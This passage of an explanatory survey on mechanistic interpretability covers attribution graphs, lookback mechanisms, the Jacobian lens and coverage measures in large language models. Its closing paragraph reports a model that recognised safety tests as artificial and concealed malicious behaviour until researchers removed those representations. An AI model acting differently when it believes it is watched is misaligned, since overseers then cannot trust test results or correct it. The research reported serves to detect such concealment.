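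A set of 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP in layer 18, does much of the addition. They form groups, each of which responds to the sum with a certain period and writes to the circle with that period. Setting all 28 to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero instead left accuracy at 86%, and most of the new errors were on problems where both numbers were large. Each neuron in Llama's MLP multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, which the small ReLU networks have no built-in way to do. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, 17 of the 28 neurons take one sum mainly from the starting point and the other mainly from the number added.

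This account is causal, holds on tasks that weren't used to train the probes, and does better than an obvious alternative. It is much less complete than the account of the small network, as Feucht and colleagues acknowledge. They studied only one model and only questions that involve addition, so they don't know what the model does when asked for the month four months before July. They also don't explain how the later layers get from 14 to February, which is the only modular step in the task.

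## How much of a large language model's reasoning such accounts cover

Researchers who studied addition in Llama already knew from smaller networks what to look for. Nobody has a similar list of candidate variables for most of what a language model does, such as answering a question about geography or writing a line of verse. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that finds candidate steps without researchers having to hypothesise an algorithm first. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024.

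### From a prompt to an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that were active while a model processed one prompt and of how strongly each affected the others. Researchers build and test one as follows:

1. Train a substitute for the MLP layers. This is a cross-layer transcoder, a set of sparse features that each read the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.
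2. Run the prompt and compare the substitute's output with the real MLP output at every layer and token. Add the difference back as an error term.
3. Fix the attention patterns, which are the weights that attention heads give to each position, at their values from the ordinary run. Do the same for the step that rescales the residual stream.
4. Calculate the connections. With these quantities fixed, a feature with activation 2 and a connection of weight 1.5 to a later feature contributes 3 to it. The contributions from features, input tokens and error terms add up to the later feature's value before its activation threshold.
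5. Prune the graph to the features and connections that most affect the output. This typically removes about nine tenths of the features and reduces the share of behaviour explained by 20%.
6. Label the remaining features, mostly by reading texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.
7. Suppress or activate these groups in the original model, and check whether the effects match the graph.

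After step 3, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the model on this prompt, but this match is not evidence for the graph, because the error term makes up whatever the features miss. If the real value is 10 and the features supply 8, the error term is 2. If the features supplied only 1, the error term would be 9 and the total would still be 10.

The evidence comes from step 7, although some of those checks can't fail either. Lindsey and colleagues hold the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, apart from the change they make, so effects on features before that layer automatically agree with the graph. They therefore rely mainly on how the model's answer changes.

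### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first derive Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features combine with features for naming a capital to raise the score of "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues tested this by setting groups of features to negative multiples of their ordinary values. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the ones for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital left the Texas features mostly intact, and the model no longer answered with a capital.

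They also ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and recorded the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This resembles an interchange intervention on a variable that holds the state, and a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain it.

However, the researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features. The features for some places that aren't US states had to be activated more strongly, so the resulting activations were more likely to be unlike any that ordinary inputs produce. The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route. An algorithm that only goes from city to state to capital would leave out part of the computation even on this prompt.

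### Planning a rhyme

A model that writes one word at a time might not choose a rhyme until it reaches the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues checked whether the model Haiku does this, using a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Haiku's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made the model write a line that led naturally to "habit". The planned word also influenced the words before it, including "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. In one test, the researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green" at different positions, and this affected the last word only when they did it at the line break.

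The researchers then activated the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the next line ended with that word in 70% of cases. This figure measures how well the features can steer a line, not how often the model plans ahead. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the word.

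### When the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure depends on which prompts they chose and what they counted as satisfying, so it doesn't mean they can explain a quarter of Haiku's reasoning. They add that even where the method succeeded, it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

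Attention causes many of the failures. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after "Aunt". The graph shows that the model's prediction of "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that an induction head attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph likewise leaves out how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

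Error terms can also hide the computation. When a prompt asked for malware using scrambled spelling, the model refused, but the graph at the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of error terms, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, even though an answer may depend on one feature having switched another off.

Researchers have started to address the missing explanation of attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents a method for finding the low-dimensional signals that make a head attend to a particular token, without using a substitute model. Human work is another obstacle. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that a person needed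 a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words.

### Tracking what characters believe

Causal abstraction can handle attention better, provided someone has a good hypothesis. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama-3-70B-Instruct follows the beliefs of characters in short stories. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither can see what the other does. The model should say that Carla believes the cup contains coffee, and that Bob's belief about it is unknown.

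The hypothesised algorithm tracks the order in which things appear:

1. Give Bob, the bottle and beer the number 1 in their respective categories, and give Carla, the cup and coffee the number 2.
2. At each drink, store the numbers of its character and object alongside the drink's own number.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, use their numbers to find the matching drink, and retrieve that drink's number, which is 2.
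4. Use this number to find the second drink in the story, and retrieve the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call the operation in steps 3 and 4 a lookback. The model stores one copy of a reference next to information that may be useful later, and another copy where that information will be used. Attention matches the two copies and moves the information to the second location.

The most informative test used a source story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. The researchers replaced the base story's activation at the last token before the answer with the source story's. If that activation contains the answer itself, Llama should output "tea". If it contains only the drink's number, 1, Llama should look up the first drink in the base story and output "beer". Llama output "beer" after swaps between layers 34 and 52, and "tea" after swaps beyond layer 56.

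"Beer" is not the right answer to either story, so copying the source's answer would not have produced it. Other swaps located the earlier steps.

| Part swapped | Predicted change | Layers that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the two drinks | The answer becomes the other drink | 33 to 38 |
| Activations at the characters and objects, with the drinks' activations held fixed | The answer becomes the other drink | 20 to 34 |
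| Activation at the last token | The answer becomes the drink in the source's numbered position | 34 to 52 |
| Activation at the last token | The answer becomes the source's answer | After 56 |

The swap in the second row works only if the drinks' activations are held fixed. Otherwise, it changes both copies of the reference, so they still match and the answer stays the same.

Each experiment used 80 cases, and the swap that should produce "tea" succeeded in all of them. By the cautious formula discussed earlier, 80 cases give a margin of error of 15 percentage points. The researchers swapped whole residual-stream vectors and also smaller subspaces. To find the subspaces, they took a fixed set of perpendicular directions from the activations and trained a mask to select the ones that gave the algorithm's answers. The mask has less freedom to produce a false match than a learned rotation,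 because it can only keep or drop existing directions.

Some stories also state that one character can see the other. Prakash and colleagues propose that Llama handles this with another lookback, which retrieves information about the character being watched. Between layers 24 and 31, swapping only the sentence about visibility or only the question and answer didn't produce the predicted change, but swapping both did. This is consistent with the model using two copies of a reference that have to match. Because the stories had only two characters, the researchers couldn't establish exactly what information the lookback retrieves.

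An attribution graph with fixed attention would probably show little more than that "coffee" in the answer came from "coffee" in the story. Prakash and colleagues explain why the model attends to that word. Their main account covers simple stories that Llama already answers correctly, though they report similar results in two other models and on a second set of stories. Someone also had to think of the algorithm before it could be tested.

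### Words that a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a method that gives researchers candidate values for the intermediate steps without training a transcoder. Researchers use it to look for directions that would make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. The method is named after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly.

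The method calculates how small changes to the residual stream at each layer affect its final state at the same and later tokens. It averages the results over positions and 1,000 prompts, then converts them into effects on the score of every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a direction at each layer. Averaging separates a direction's general tendency to make the model say "spider" from effects specific to one sentence.

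Gurnee and colleagues test whether a model uses these directions by swapping the activation's coordinates on two of them and leaving everything perpendicular to both unchanged. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The direction for "spider" is active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the coordinates for "spider" and "ant" changes the answer to 6.

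On 50 such prompts, the swap made the predicted answer the model's first choice 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The direction for "ant" might already contain a little of "6", so the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swaps of the intermediate word took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it computes the number.

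They then built a separate representation of each intermediate concept by averaging activations over prompts that imply it in different ways. They split this representation into two parts, one that could be rebuilt from at most 25 lens directions and one containing the rest, and repeated the swap with each part on 90 prompts.

| Part swapped | Share of the representation's variance | Swaps that produced the predicted answer |
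|---|---|---|
| Part built from lens directions | About 10–15% | 61% |
| Remainder | About 85–90% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant lens coordinates held at their ordinary values | About 85–90% | 6% |

Most of the remainder's effect therefore came through the lens directions in later layers. A component's size was a very poor indicator of its importance for these answers.

Other tasks barely depended on the lens directions. When the researchers swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" while Sonnet read a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo as an author in the passage's language but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten most active lens directions at each position barely affected simple classification, but in the strongest version of the test it reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero.

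Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to a global workspace, a term from a theory in which the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. They are comparing how the model uses information and take no position on whether it has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model.

In causal-model terms, the lens is better at finding the values of variables than at finding the rules that connect them. The "spider" result, for example, doesn't show how the weights map "spider" to eight legs. The lens also has directions only for concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the network.

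### Measuring what is left out

The simplest measure of coverage is how well a model still works when researchers replace its activations with the part they can explain. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and the model then performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. A reconstruction that looks good by other measures may therefore still lose much of the model's capability.

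When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of a small 18-layer model with their largest transcoder and left out the error terms, the model's top next-token prediction stayed the same on half of the test prompts. They had chosen prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so this test was harder than one on ordinary text. For Haiku, they report an error of 21.7% in reconstructing the MLP outputs, but we can't tell from this how many of its answers would change.

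Two measures describe how much of the model's reasoning a single graph covers. Completeness is the share of the important inputs to each step that comes from features rather than error terms. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that can be traced all the way back to the prompt. If features supply 80% of the input at every step, 64% of the influence remains traceable after two steps and 51% after three. One example graph had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61.

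Removing nodes to make a graph easier to read reduces its coverage further. For one prompt, cutting a graph from 236 nodes to 27 lowered its completeness from 0.87 to 0.58. These scores apply to the model only if the substitute works the same way. When researchers changed features in both, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later but grew less alike in the layers after that.

What an account leaves unexplained can matter even when it is small, because coverage is usually an average. If a model behaves badly on one prompt in 10,000, an account could miss that behaviour and lose only 0.01% of its score. The Jacobian lens directions also carry most of the intermediate steps but never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations, so an account could explain 90% of the variation and still miss most of what carries those steps.

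The share of components covered can mislead in a similar way. A transcoder might have a clear label for nearly every feature but no feature for the concept that determines a particular answer. If two features have the same function, labelling both raises the count without explaining any more of the behaviour.

### Training networks with smaller circuits

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained transformers with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron has few connections. They report that circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary (dense) models with a similar prediction loss. The circuit alone was enough to perform the task, and removing it from an otherwise intact network severely damaged performance.

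At a given network size, forcing more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the model worse at predicting text. Larger networks improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their comparison with dense models is fair for networks of similar ability, but these networks are far less capable than commercial models.

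Marin-Llobet and Heimer found that single weights are interpretable far more often in sparse networks than in a dense model. To connect results from sparse networks to existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse network alongside a dense one, with linear maps that translate between their activations at each layer. A researcher could then find a circuit in the sparse network and test the corresponding change in the dense one. If the translation loses information, though, the circuit may explain the sparse network better than the dense one.

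### Full understanding or useful partial accounts

Gao still thinks researchers should try to understand networks completely. In his December 2025 essay "An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability", he argues that behaviour often fits several explanations, especially if a model might be hiding its aims. He compares mechanistic understanding to a debugger, which lets a programmer inspect a running program instead of guessing from a few printed messages. He also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, and argues that researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

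Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind defended the opposite choice that month in "A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability". Nanda had led the work on modular addition, but his team was disappointed by the progress of full reverse-engineering, including its own. It thought existing methods struggled with large models, long chains of reasoning and models that act over many steps. The team had moved to problems with a measurable result, such as discovering a hidden goal trained into a model. It recommends trying simple methods first and looking for a circuit only if a probe or the model's written reasoning doesn't answer the question.

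The two sides still share some methods. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and other groups replicated and extended attribution graphs, and Neuronpedia, a website with interpretability tools, published their work.

Cammarata returned to neurons in October 2026. This change of mind favours the ambitious side, because a network with interpretable neurons would be easier to reverse-engineer, but Nanda was not convinced.

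The results with large models support Nanda's view of what is practical now. Researchers have found convincing intermediate steps in particular cases, but nobody has come close to a complete account of even a small commercial model. Nanda's approach, like other ability-based approaches, can reward success that rests on a false theory. A demanding task makes this less likely, especially if the method must work on models the researcher has not seen.

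The coverage needed also depends on the claim. Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to find words such as "fake" and "fictional" in a model's activations during safety tests, a sign that it recognised the tests as artificial. When they removed these representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways it had previously concealed. They could discover this with a very incomplete account of the model. Showing that a model has no hidden aim is much harder, because the aim could be in the unexplained part. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would quite likely miss computations that matter for safety.
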